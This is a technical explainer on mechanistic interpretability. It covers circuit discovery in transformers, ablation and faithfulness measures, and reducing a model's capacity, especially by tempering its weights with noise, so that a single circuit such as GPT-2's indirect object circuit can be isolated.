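# Reducing a Model's Capacity to Isolate a Circuit: Methods, Trade-offs and Failures

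## Why one behaviour is hard to isolate in a full model

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal computations produce its behaviour. Researchers usually choose one narrow behaviour, called the target behaviour, and look for the parts of the network that produce it. In a network of ordinary size, those parts also contribute to other behaviours, and other parts affect the same outputs. One response is capacity reduction, in which the researcher shrinks the network, removes connections or adds noise, and then studies the target behaviour in the reduced network.

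A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations that use adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, which measures how wrong the network's predictions are on average. A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) by computing a raw score, or logit, for each candidate and converting the scores into probabilities. The loss is high when the model assigns a low probability to the token that actually came next.

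A neuron is a unit of the network that multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. The output is called its activation. Transformers, the design behind most current language models, group their neurons into blocks called MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), which process each position in the text separately. Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head computes how relevant every earlier position is, then copies over a mixture of their contents, weighted by relevance.

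Heads and MLPs pass their results on through the residual stream, a running list of numbers at each position. Every component reads from the stream and adds its output back. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, set out this view, which in symbols is

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

where h_ℓ is the stream after layer ℓ and h′_ℓ is the stream just after that layer's attention heads have written to it. Since everything is addition, the final state of the stream is the sum of the input and of every component's output. Any component can therefore influence any later one directly, and a researcher can draw the whole model as a graph with components as nodes and flows of information as edges.

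### Circuits and the indirect object task

A circuit is the set of components and connections in a model that carries out one behaviour. The standard example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. In one prompt, Mary and John go to a store together, and the text breaks off after "John gave a drink to". The model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher score (logit) than the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 such prompts, and the average gap between the two, called the logit difference, was 3.56.

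The circuit works in roughly three steps. Some heads detect that "John" has already appeared. Others use that signal to steer later heads away from "John". A final group, the name mover heads, copies the remaining name to the output. Including supporting and backup heads, the circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads. If each head counts separately at each position in the text, the circuit makes up 1.1% of the total.

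This kind of explanation can be tested. If GPT-2 small relies on detecting the repeated name, it should make more errors when a passage repeats both names. Repeating both raised the share of prompts on which it preferred the wrong name from 0.7% to 23.4%. In a control that added an extra mention of "John" instead, the error rate was only 0.4%.

### Three sources of entanglement

Wang and colleagues needed a great deal of manual work to find this circuit, and parts of it remain unexplained. One behaviour is hard to isolate because its mechanism is mixed with everything else the network does, a problem called entanglement.

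One likely cause is superposition, the storing of more concepts than a layer has neurons. A layer of *d* neurons has room for only *d* directions at exact right angles to each other, but for many more that are nearly at right angles. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes the hypothesis that networks give each concept its own nearly perpendicular direction. Activating one concept then slightly activates others, but this interference stays low as long as the concepts are rare, since rare concepts seldom occur together. Individual neurons end up responding to several unrelated concepts, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) produced the effect in tiny artificial networks and pointed to similar neurons in real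 ones. It describes the basic phenomenon as likely to carry over to real models, but expresses much less confidence about the detailed geometry. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) restates the hypothesis as the idea that an ordinary model approximates a much larger network in which the concepts would be separate.

Even a component with one clear function may serve many behaviours. Induction heads continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text, and *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) lists them among the simple parts that contribute to many tasks. In the indirect object circuit, they help to signal that a name has appeared before. In GPT-2 Medium, 78% of the heads in the indirect object circuit also belong to the circuit for a task about the colours of objects.

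That overlap could mean that the two tasks share an algorithm, or only that every task needs the same heads. Li and Subramani (2026) tested this in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* by switching off one task's circuit and measuring the damage to all six tasks, in five models. With circuits made of whole heads and MLP blocks, and their main search method, removing a task's own circuit lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit did. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits had 17 components in common, 14 of them MLP blocks. Circuits made of single neurons were far more specific, with a gap of 29.4 points, but they varied from prompt to prompt. The neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's prompts typically made up 3.9% of the circuit for any one prompt, against 88.6% for whole components. Using smaller components therefore doesn't remove the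 difficulty. Reuse makes a single task harder to explain, though Li and Subramani add that it may be good for the model, since general-purpose parts could help it cope with new tasks.

Memorised special cases are a third source of difficulty. If the training text mentioned a certain pair of names together very often, the model might favour the right answer on a test prompt with those names, whether or not it computes who gave what to whom. The memorised association lowers the loss on that prompt, so a search for everything that helps on the test prompts will find it along with the general mechanism. Each case has little effect by itself (one more correct answer out of *n* raises accuracy by 1/*n*), but a large model can store a great many.

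There is little direct evidence of memorisation in the indirect object task, but there are signs that one circuit doesn't account for every prompt. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that the circuit of Wang and colleagues reproduced the model's logit difference well on average but badly on many single prompts, with the middle half of the scores spanning as much as 50 percentage points. Special cases would produce such a spread, but so would other things, including the way the score is calculated. It is divided by the full model's logit difference, so it becomes extreme when that difference is near zero.

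### Looking for a circuit in the intact model

The usual approach leaves the trained model as it is. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes a workflow common to many earlier studies. Researchers choose a behaviour, a set of prompts that elicits it and a metric for how strongly it appears. They decide how finely to divide the model, for instance into heads and MLP blocks or into single neurons. Then they repeatedly remove pieces and keep the smallest set that preserves the behaviour.

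Researchers remove a piece by ablation. They run the model while overwriting a component's output, or the signal along one connection, with an uninformative value that they have to choose.

- Zero ablation sets the output to zero. It is simple, but zero is an arbitrary number, and later components may depend on the usual average level of the output.
- Mean ablation substitutes the component's average output over some set of prompts. This erases whatever varies across those prompts and keeps whatever is constant. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences of the same form with three unrelated names, which removed the information about who was the indirect object but kept the fact that a name should come next.
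- Interchange ablation, also known as resample ablation or activation patching, substitutes the output that the component produces on a different prompt, typically one with a small change that alters the right answer.

The choice of ablation method can change which connections appear necessary. Miller and colleagues demonstrate this with a tiny transformer that was compiled from a known program rather than trained. The program computes what fraction of the characters so far are the letter x, and one connection carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. That connection looks unnecessary under interchange ablation, which leaves the information intact, but essential under zero ablation, which destroys it. Neither result is wrong, because the ablation method partly determines what the task is, and a researcher has to say whether working out the position belongs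 to it. Larger models are also sensitive to this choice. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), circuits kept between 14% and 68% accuracy under mean ablation on the kind of input they came from, while zero ablation made the larger models fail almost completely.

Once a researcher has a candidate circuit, the next thing to establish is its faithfulness, the degree to which it does what the model does, for the same reasons. In practice researchers ablate everything outside the circuit and measure how much of the behaviour survives. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses the formula

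faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where m is the average value of the metric, C the circuit, M the full model and ∅ the model with everything ablated. A perfect circuit scores 1. Wang and colleagues used a simpler ratio, the circuit's logit difference over the full model's, and got 87%. When Miller and colleagues varied the ablation on the same circuit, changing for example whether it hit components or connections, scores ranged from below 0% to above 100%. A faithfulness figure without its ablation method means very little.

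These scores also test only half of the definition, whether the circuit does the same thing as the full model. They provide little evidence that it does so for the same reasons. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads compensated. A circuit that omits those backup heads can score well despite missing part of the mechanism. Wang and colleagues therefore also required completeness, meaning that the circuit and the full model should respond alike when both lose the same parts. The circuit appeared to pass when they removed parts at random, but a deliberate search for removals that it would fail found sets of heads for which the two differed by up to 87% of the original logit difference.

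Testing every connection by hand is slow, and three methods automate the search. ACDC (Conmy and colleagues) starts at the output and works backwards, ablating one connection at a time and deleting it if the model's predictions change by less than a set threshold. On a task where GPT-2 small must complete a date with a later year, it kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates each connection's effect instead of testing it separately. It multiplies the change in what a connection carries by the gradient of the metric, which measures how sensitive the metric is to small changes there. EAP takes two forward passes and one backward pass for all connections together, while ACDC needs a forward pass for each (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). The estimate assumes that effects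 are linear, which they often aren't.

Edge Pruning treats the search as a training problem. In 2024, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, froze the model's weights and gave each connection a dial *z* between 0 and 1, so that the receiving component gets

z · (normal activation) + (1 − z) · (activation from the altered prompt)

Gradient descent then adjusts the dials to close as many connections as possible while changing the model's predictions as little as possible. At the end, each dial is set to 0 or 1. The table shows Bhaskar and colleagues' comparison of the three methods on the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, with about 96.6% of connections removed. Divergence measures how much the circuit's predictions differ from the full model's, and choosing between the two names at random would score about 0.69.

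| Method | Divergence, 200 examples | Time, 200 examples | Divergence, 100,000 examples | Time, 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 18,783 s | too slow to run | – |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 s | 3.78 | 12,260 s |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 2,756 s | 0.20 | 3,042 s |

Edge Pruning also worked on a much bigger model, CodeLlama-13B, which has 13 billion parameters. Bhaskar and colleagues used the method to look for the circuit that evaluates expressions such as "(not False) and False". They kept 1,041 of the model's 3,872,820 connections, under 0.03%, and the circuit answered 79.25% of the problems correctly, compared with 82% for the full model.

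Bhaskar and colleagues acknowledge that, even after this large reduction, a thousand connections between large components is still a lot to understand. They also warn that a circuit can match the model's outputs perfectly and still misrepresent how the model produces them. The circuit found also depends on the search method. Li and Subramani compared two automated methods and found that their circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, on a scale where 1 means identical. By comparison, circuits that one of those methods found for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56.

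A search for a circuit in an intact model can only choose among the parts that training produced. If a neuron stores four concepts, a circuit that includes that neuron includes all four.

### Capacity and effective complexity

Capacity reduction changes the parts themselves. A model's parameter count is the number of weights it has, while its effective complexity is how much of that capacity it uses. A square matrix with a thousand rows has a million entries, but if its rank is 10 (its outputs vary in only ten independent directions), about 20,000 numbers are enough to specify it. Similarly, a weight that could change by a tenth without affecting the loss holds less information than one that must be exact to four digits. One estimate of effective complexity, the learning coefficient, builds on this idea of how much weights can change without affecting the loss.

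A researcher can lower several quantities:

- the number of parameters, by studying a smaller model;
- the number of nonzero weights, as in weight-sparse models, where training holds most weights at exactly zero;
- the rank of the weight matrices;
- the number of connections between components, which Edge Pruning reduces without touching the weights;
- the precision of the weights relative to noise, by adding random disturbances that swamp their finer digits.

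Reducing the number of neurons in a model has a different effect from limiting its nonzero weights. A model with fewer neurons may have to pack its concepts more tightly, which would make superposition worse. A limit on nonzero weights allows as many neurons as before but restricts how many others each one can connect to.

The central idea is to reduce one of these quantities until the model keeps the target behaviour but loses its confounders, the other mechanisms that affect the same prompts. *Dmitry's koan*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, describes this as choosing a level of precision at which to study a network, with the level set by some natural complexity parameter, such as model size or length of training. For the indirect object task, the ideal reduced model would still prefer "Mary" to "John" because "John" is the repeated name, but would no longer have the capacity for memorised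 pairs of names or for most of the unrelated work that its heads and neurons once did. The approach works only if the confounders disappear before the target behaviour does. If the general mechanism needs more capacity than the memorised cases do, the model will lose the general mechanism first.

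## Deciding how far to reduce the model

A researcher who reduces a model has to decide when to stop. *Dmitry's koan*, a January 2025 essay by the interpretability researcher Dmitry Vaintrob, argues that all interpretability work, including work on intact models, depends on a similar choice: "There is only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision." An explanation that roughly accounts for a network's behaviour may not account for it exactly, so anyone who offers one has to say how precise it is meant to be.

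### Two extremes of precision

The roughest option is an n-gram model, which predicts the next word from counts of short word sequences. In Vaintrob's example of a Llama language model with 80 billion parameters, sequences of up to three or four words account for most of the difference in loss between that model and an untrained one. A personal computer can produce these counts without training anything, but nobody would accept them as an explanation of Llama. An n-gram model still has a higher loss than GPT-1 or even a much smaller transformer. Most of the fall in loss is easy to get, and the abilities that make a large model interesting account for only a small part of it.

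Simple statistics can also describe much of the variation in individual predictions. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) examined over 1,400 saved copies of models from different stages of training. It found that three measures explained up to 98% of the variance in the probabilities that the models gave to words: how common the word is, its n-gram probability, and how close its meaning is to that of the words before it. But the test words came from single sentences, where long-range context can't contribute. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) used longer passages and found that predictions of web text kept improving until the models had about 10,000 characters of context, whereas a four-word sequence covers a few dozen characters at most.

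The opposite extreme is a complete account, which would have to cover noise in the training data, accidents of training such as the random starting weights, and every memorised example. Vaintrob cites results suggesting that each unused direction in a network's weights can store about one training example. If a network that classifies handwritten digits needs only 10% of its parameters for general rules, it could fill the other 90% with special cases. Explaining everything that lowers the loss would mean explaining all of those cases.

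Counting only what helps on new text doesn't solve the problem. If fans of an obscure novel post the same quotation a few dozen times, copies will probably end up in both the training and test text. Memorising the quotation then improves the test loss, even though it is hardly a general mechanism.

Vaintrob's follow-up, *The generalization phase diagram*, ranks circuits by efficiency, which is roughly how much a circuit improves performance divided by its complexity. For example, a program that conjugates French verbs with very little memory should store the rule for regular verbs before the exceptions, because the rule covers far more verbs for its length.

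The follow-up also uses a toy problem to show how quickly a program can grow as the allowed error shrinks. With an alphabet of 100 letters, a program receives a string of ten letters and must answer 1 if the string begins with any prefix on a fixed list, and 0 otherwise. The list has one prefix of one letter, 100 of two letters, 10,000 of three letters, and so on up to ten. Longer prefixes are more numerous but each matches fewer strings, so each length accounts for a separate 1% of all strings. A program that always answers 0 is wrong 10% of the time. Storing the one-letter prefix reduces the error to 9%, adding the 100 two-letter prefixes reduces it to 8%, and adding the 10,000 three-letter prefixes reduces it to 7%. Removing the last percentage point takes another 10^18 prefixes. The best program is three lines long at one level of error and astronomically large at another, so asking for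 "the" program makes little sense without giving the level.

### The general recipe

*Dmitry's koan* proposes setting the level of precision with a complexity dial, *c*. At c = 1 the model is intact, and at c = 0 it guesses at random. The recipe has four steps.

1. Define a family of models M_c along the dial. Neighbouring settings should ideally have similar weights and similar circuits, so that a finding at one setting is informative about the next.
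2. Measure the loss L_c at a range of settings between 0 and 1.
3. Decide on the wanted precision, expressed as a loss L somewhere between the intact model's loss and that of random guessing. Find the setting c* at which L_c* is approximately L.
4. Run the interpretability experiment on M_c*.

Measuring loss makes different methods of reducing a model comparable. A rank of 64 and a noise level of 0.1 share no units, but both may produce a loss of 3.8. Vaintrob warns that loss is a flawed scale because fine-tuning (further training for a particular use) shifts it unpredictably, and many models could lower their loss just by scaling up their largest logits. Measuring accuracy instead avoids the problem with logits.

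Vaintrob sees nothing wrong with studying a narrow behaviour such as the indirect object task in the intact model. The scale of precision becomes important when researchers claim that a result is complete. In his example, an activation patching experiment, copying activations from another prompt into late layers made the model answer as though it had that prompt's context, while the model corrected for copies into early layers. This suggests that the early layers gather all the context and the late layers only process the result. But copying activations also damages the model's performance, so "all" is hard to defend in the intact model. If researchers found a degree of reduction at which copying into late layers no longer raised the loss, the claim would hold at that scale of precision.

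### Reducing as far as the effect survives

The recipe doesn't say which loss to aim for, and several readers found the essay confusing. Vaintrob posted a clarification the next day, *Why you should try degrading NN behavior in experiments*. It starts from the fact that interventions on a network nearly always make its performance worse. When an intervention also produces a neat effect, the researcher may have found a real circuit, or may have combined pieces of many circuits that look like a single circuit only because of how the experiment works. It is hard to tell which in an intact model.

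Vaintrob suggests reducing the model until the intervention no longer does much harm to the reduced model's general performance, but the effect still appears. By then the model has little spare complexity for some other mechanism to be producing the effect. In the comments on *Dmitry's koan*, he gave the rule of thumb of degrading the model as much as possible while the experiment still works.

He added the condition that the researcher should not design the degradation with the experiment in mind. A procedure built to preserve an effect tends to preserve it whether or not the intact model has a separate circuit for it. The effect's survival is better evidence of a separate circuit when the procedure used no information about the target behaviour.

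*Circuit Condensation* (2026) ranks a model's connections by their importance to one behaviour, removes the weakest, and trains a small add-on to the weights so that the remaining connections reproduce the original outputs. This can give a much smaller circuit, but the circuit is small partly because of the training, so the method needs separate evidence that the circuit still describes the original model. One piece of evidence is that the condensed circuits predicted the original model's failures better than circuits of the same size from the unmodified model.

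Vaintrob prefers to control the reduction with tempering, which adds noise to the weights and tolerates a higher loss as the temperature rises. He expects it to remove the least efficient circuits first. Similarly, a physicist who wants to study hydrogen atoms instead of hydrogen molecules can heat the gas until the molecules break apart.

In this picture, each real circuit has a "temperature of entanglement" with the rest of the model. Intervening on the circuit below this temperature disturbs many other things. Most of those are gone at higher temperatures, so the same intervention gives a much cleaner result, provided that the circuit itself has survived. There is a usable range only if the circuit breaks down at a higher temperature than its entanglement does. Vaintrob calls the idea imprecise and gives no formula for it, so a researcher would have to find the temperature of entanglement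 by raising the temperature and watching the side effects. He also takes a behaviour that persists to higher temperatures to be more general, which makes the width of the range informative.

Some theory supports treating temperature as a setting of precision. In *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, Chen and Murfet (2025) proved under certain assumptions that sufficiently small patterns in the data don't affect estimates of the learning coefficient, and they describe the inverse of temperature as a "resolution dial". *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) reports that these estimates change with temperature in practice, in ways that researchers don't yet fully understand.

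*Interpreting Complexity* shows the effect in a small transformer that had learned both addition and multiplication with remainders. The experiment sampled noisy versions of the model and grouped problems whose losses rose and fell in similar ways. At high temperatures the two tasks separated sharply, except that single-digit multiplications were grouped with the additions. At lower temperatures smaller groups appeared, many containing problems with the same answer, and more of the multiplications joined the additions. A researcher asking whether the two tasks share machinery would get a different impression at each temperature. The groupings are only correlations, though, and nobody has yet checked them by ablating the circuits they seem to indicate.

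### The natural scale

*Dmitry's koan* also proposed a default level of precision, the natural scale. It is the gap in loss between the model under study and a much better one, which serves as a stand-in for a perfect predictor. The researcher degrades the model by about the same amount again:

L = L_M + (L_M − L_best)

where L_M is the intact model's loss and L_best the better model's. If the intact model has a loss of 3.3 and the best available model 2.8, the gap is 0.5 and the target is 3.8. The reasoning is that a model which already misses the ideal by 0.5 is an approximation with errors of that size, so details worth much less than that are finer than its own errors. Vaintrob suggested that a behaviour counts as general, for that model, if it survives this much degradation.

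The natural scale has an advantage over the Watanabe temperature, the usual setting in research on learning coefficients. The Watanabe temperature depends only on the number of training examples, so two models trained on equally large datasets would get the same setting even if one was far better than the other.

In the comments, however, Vaintrob called natural scales "much too fine for most modern experiments" and said he had something much rougher in mind. This fits his rule of degrading the model as far as possible. The natural scale depends on the whole model's loss, not on the circuit. A robust circuit may survive far more degradation, and its confounders may also survive degradation to the natural scale.

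### A worked example

Suppose a researcher has a candidate circuit for the indirect object task and five settings for how far to reduce the model. The researcher makes a reduced model at each setting and measures its overall loss and its accuracy at choosing between the two names. The researcher then ablates the circuit, measures the accuracy again, and records the off-target damage, which is how much the loss rises on unrelated text. All the numbers below are invented.

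| Setting | Overall loss | Target accuracy | Target accuracy, circuit ablated | Off-target damage (rise in loss) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (intact) | 3.30 | 99% | 56% | 0.42 |
| 2 | 3.45 | 98% | 54% | 0.25 |
| 3 | 3.80 | 97% | 52% | 0.08 |
| 4 | 4.30 | 95% | 51% | 0.02 |
| 5 | 5.20 | 61% | 50% | 0.01 |

In the intact model, ablating the circuit brings accuracy close to the 50% expected from guessing, so the model needs the circuit for the task. The ablation also does a lot of harm to other behaviours, which means the ablated components also contribute to those behaviours. At setting 4, the model still does the task and depends on the circuit to do it, but ablating the circuit harms almost nothing else. At setting 5, ablation does even less off-target damage, but the target behaviour has mostly disappeared. Setting 4 is therefore the best of the five.

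If the best available model has a loss of 2.80, the natural scale would give setting 3, where off-target damage is still four times as high as at setting 4.

A reduced model has less performance to lose, so off-target damage would fall somewhat even if the circuit were no better isolated. To correct for this, the researcher can divide the damage by the model's advantage over random guessing. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, guessing gives a loss of about 10.8. The intact model's loss is 7.5 lower, and the ablation destroys 5.6% of that advantage. At setting 4, the advantage is 6.5 and the ablation destroys only 0.3% of it, so the reduced model's lower performance doesn't account for most of the improvement.

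Fixing the thresholds beforehand, for instance at least 90% target accuracy and at most 0.05 off-target damage, and confirming the result on new prompts reduces the risk of picking a setting that looks clean by luck. A finer search between settings 4 and 5 might find a slightly better one. If no setting had met both thresholds, the researcher would conclude that this dial can't separate the circuit from its surroundings, though another might.

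### Using more than one dial

Methods of reducing a model differ in what they remove first. Vaintrob expects tempering to remove memorised cases and other details that help on few inputs. Going back to an earlier training checkpoint removes whatever is hard to learn, and may well keep memorised material. The order in which confounders disappear matters as much as the amount of reduction. *Why you should try degrading NN behavior in experiments* suggests that different experiments need different methods or combinations of them.

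Combining noise with an early checkpoint could work better than using either alone. Suppose that the indirect object circuit shares its components with a store of memorised name pairs and a sophisticated mechanism for keeping track of characters through a long story. Noise removes the name pairs, but the story mechanism is useful enough to survive. An early checkpoint has the name pairs but not yet the story mechanism. Adding noise to the early checkpoint might therefore isolate the indirect object circuit. In his replies to comments, Vaintrob describes this as getting rid of behaviours above and below the range of interest. The target has to survive both reductions, and a circuit that only just survives one probably won't survive both.

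Even similar-sounding ways of reducing a model may remove behaviours in a different order. A commenter on *Dmitry's koan* compared limiting a model's size with limiting its training data. A small model with unlimited data would learn the most important parts of the data and ignore rare ones, while a large model with little data would learn a coarse version of everything and miss the fine details and exceptions. A rule that applies only to a rare kind of text might therefore disappear when size is limited but survive when data is limited.

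### Objections

*Dmitry's koan* proposes experiments but reports none, and the comments include several doubts about whether they would work. One is that circuits may not disappear in a neat order. Heating hydrogen works because breaking up its molecules takes a very different amount of energy from breaking up its atoms. Vaintrob agreed that networks probably lack such wide gaps. He expects an inefficient circuit to fade exponentially once the temperature passes a level characteristic of that circuit, so near-complete removal is possible in principle. But he expects many unwanted behaviours to be only partly switched off. He thinks simple circuits could plausibly separate almost as cleanly as in physics, and that most other things will "decay more messily".

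Evidence about language points the same way. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language*, measured how uncertainty about the next token falls as the context gets longer. They describe the result by a power law,

H_n − H_∞ ≈ n^(−γ)

where H_n is the uncertainty that remains after n tokens of context and H_∞ is what would remain after unlimited context. They estimated γ at 0.325 for a set of simple children's stories and 0.265 for Wikipedia articles. This means that each doubling of the context removes about the same share of the removable uncertainty, 20% for the stories and 17% for Wikipedia, however long the context already is. No particular length marks the point where short-range patterns end and long-range ones begin. Scheibner and colleagues likewise found "no obvious cutoff" in web text, although predictions of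 poetry did seem to level off.

The weights of trained networks show a similar pattern. Vaintrob's later post *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* discusses singular values, which measure how strongly a weight matrix acts in each of its independent directions. Sorted by size, most of them roughly follow a power law with an exponent between 0.3 and 0.5. With an exponent of 0.4, the tenth value is 40% of the first, the hundredth is 16% and the thousandth is 6%, so there is no obvious place to cut.

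These findings make it unlikely that a single setting of the dial separates the important parts of a whole language model from the unimportant ones. They are less of a problem for a single circuit. *The generalization phase diagram* predicts that a large model contains probably millions of overlapping behaviours, and adding up millions of abrupt changes at different points would produce a smooth curve. One circuit could still be well separated from the mechanisms that confound it. The overall loss can't show whether it is, so the worked example also tracks target accuracy and off-target damage.

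Another objection is that two reduced models with the same loss may have lost different circuits. A commenter imagined a robust circuit X alongside two fragile circuits, A and B. Most noisy versions of the model at a given loss might damage either A or B, but not both. Vaintrob had recommended running the experiment on a single sampled version. If that version had lost B, the researcher could mistake A for a circuit as robust as X.

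The obvious remedy is to repeat the experiment on several versions and see whether the results agree. If each version is equally likely to lose A or B, five independent versions have only a 1 in 16 chance of all losing the same one. Averaging the results isn't enough, because an average would show A and B both half working even if no single version behaves that way.

The last doubt is that some mechanisms may exist only above a certain scale. An algorithm may be simple to describe but need a lot of capacity before it works. The commenter who raised this suggested in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, which may emerge only in large models. The explanation of an ordinary circuit should be nearly complete in heavily reduced models and become gradually less complete as capacity increases. For a mechanism with a critical scale, the explanation would instead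 work best near that scale and fail on both sides of it.

Vaintrob's replies in the thread don't deal with this case, but in his follow-up he accepts that general solutions often need more complex circuits than memorised ones, and that the best available method can change abruptly as capacity changes. A reduced model might therefore produce the target behaviour by a different method from the intact model. Requiring neighbouring settings to have similar weights gives some protection, because it rules out a small model trained from scratch, which could have found its own solution. It doesn't help if the mechanism needs nearly all of the model's capacity. If target accuracy collapses at the first small reduction on every dial the researcher tries, they probably have to work with the intact model.

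## Reducing a model by adding noise to its weights

Tempering, Vaintrob's preferred way of reducing a model, draws new weights at random from the region around the trained ones. It favours weights with low loss, and the temperature sets how strongly. Each sample is a complete network, so researchers can run circuit experiments on it.

### Sampling at a chosen temperature

Tempering draws a setting of the weights, w, with probability proportional to

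exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)|w − w*|²)

where

- w* stands for the trained weights;
- L(w) is the average loss on n examples when the weights are w;
- β is the inverse temperature, so a hotter model has a lower β;
- γ sets how strongly the draw favours weights close to w*.

The first term makes high-loss settings improbable, and the second makes distant ones improbable. Without the second term, a long run could drift to distant weights that do the task by another method.

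Since n and β appear only as a product, we can combine them into a single temperature, t = 1/(nβ), which has the same units as the loss. If two weight settings are equally far from w*, the one with the higher loss is 2.7 times less probable when the difference in loss is t, and about 150 times less probable when it is 5t.

A network has far too many possible settings for anyone to score them all. Researchers instead take a random walk that visits settings at approximately the right frequencies. The usual method is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), in which each step changes the weights by

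Δw = (ε/2)[−nβ∇L_m(w) + γ(w* − w)] + η

Here ε is the step size, ∇L_m is the gradient of the loss on a random batch of m examples, and η is fresh Gaussian noise with variance ε in every weight. The gradient term moves the network towards a lower loss, the γ term pulls it back towards w*, and the noise moves it randomly. In this version, which Chen and Murfet use, the noise has the same variance at every temperature. Raising the temperature lowers β, so the gradient term counteracts the noise less strongly.

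### Why plain noise gives a different result

Adding Gaussian noise once to every weight is much easier than tempering, but it damages different things. Suppose that near the trained solution the loss rises by 100u² + 0.01v², where u and v are the changes in two weights. Plain noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 raises the loss by about 1 on average, almost entirely because of u. Tempering at t = 0.02, with γ small enough to ignore, gives u a standard deviation of 0.01 and v a standard deviation of 1. Each weight then adds t/2 to the loss on average, for a total of 0.02. Tempering therefore disturbs v ten times as much as plain noise does, but raises the loss by only a fiftieth as much.

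Circuits should behave the same way. Plain noise first breaks the circuits that are most sensitive to small weight changes, however useful they are. In tempering, the gradient term keeps repairing damage to useful circuits but leaves damage that hardly affects the loss.

That protection covers only what the loss measures. If the sampling data never require a behaviour, the gradient does nothing to preserve its circuit. Dong (2026), in *The Kinetics of Training*, found a similar dependence on the data during ordinary training. Small networks learned a task that made up 25% of their data, and Dong then lowered that share. At 2%, all eight networks kept the ability for another 30,000 steps. At 0.1%, only two did, and at zero, none did.

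The choice of sampling data is therefore part of the reduction, and it can conflict with Vaintrob's condition that the experimenter should not design the degradation around the target behaviour. Broad text satisfies the condition, but a researcher has to check that it contains the behaviour often enough.

### The learning coefficient

The learning coefficient, λ, measures how tightly the data constrain the weights. The weight settings near w* whose loss is within δ of the minimum form a region, and its volume shrinks roughly like δ^λ as δ decreases.

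With one weight and a loss of w², the acceptable settings lie within δ^(1/2) of zero, so the learning coefficient λ is 1/2. With a loss of w⁴, which is flatter at the bottom, λ is 1/4, and a weight that has no effect adds nothing to λ. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) gives an example with two weights, u and v, and a loss of (u + v)². The loss stays the same when a change in v cancels a change in u, so λ is still 1/2. A model whose *d* weights all matter separately has λ = d/2, and each direction in which the weights can move without changing the loss lowers λ. This is why λ can serve as a measure of effective complexity.

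Nobody can measure the volume directly in a large network, but tempering gives an estimate:

λ̂ = nβ(average loss of the samples − loss of the trained model)

The estimate is the average rise in loss divided by t. In the example with u and v, the loss rose by 0.02 on average at t = 0.02, so the estimate is 1, or one half for each constrained weight.

The formula can also predict the rise in loss from the estimated coefficient, since the rise at temperature t is λ̂t. If the coefficient is 2,000 at t = 0.0001, the loss should rise by about 0.2. A rise of 0.5 would require a temperature two and a half times as high if the coefficient stayed constant, and a higher one if the coefficient falls as the temperature rises. A researcher therefore still has to measure the loss at several temperatures, as in the general recipe.

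### Which circuits survive

A short calculation shows why temperature should act as a cutoff on circuit efficiency (ΔL/C, the improvement in loss divided by complexity).

Suppose that a circuit works only when the weights lie in a fraction e^(−C) of the space within the sampler's reach. If the loss played no part, a random sample would contain the circuit with odds of about e^(−C). But the circuit lowers the loss by ΔL, which makes each of those settings e^(ΔL/t) times as probable. Multiplying the two gives odds of e^(ΔL/t − C), and these favour the circuit when

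ΔL/C > t

So a circuit survives while its efficiency exceeds the temperature. For instance, a circuit with a complexity of 10 that improves the loss by 0.02 has an efficiency of 0.002. At t = 0.001, the odds are about 22,000 to 1 in favour of keeping it. At t = 0.002 they are even, and at t = 0.004 they are about 150 to 1 against.

The calculation treats circuits as independent and as either present or absent. *Memorization-generalization in practice*, another post in Vaintrob's series, uses the same picture but adds that real circuits are "fuzzy", each with a small range of efficiencies. The post makes the testable prediction that an interpretability experiment on a tempered model should fail if it depends on circuits that the noise has removed, and should still work if it depends on those that remain.

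The threshold has to rise with t, because heating removes circuits. A threshold of 1/t would mean that heating brings them back, so it makes sense only if t is inverse temperature. *Interpreting Complexity* reverses the direction in one place. It first explains, correctly, that a high temperature lets the sampler explore more widely, but later says that high temperatures harm only inefficient circuits and low temperatures harm efficient ones. Its results fit the first explanation.

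### The Watanabe temperature

On any dataset, a network can form a circuit that memorises a single example. With n examples, this circuit improves average accuracy by 1/n and adds a roughly constant amount of complexity, so its efficiency is about 1/n. *The generalization phase diagram* treats this as the minimum efficiency a general mechanism needs to be useful, because a network could memorise examples instead of learning a less efficient mechanism.

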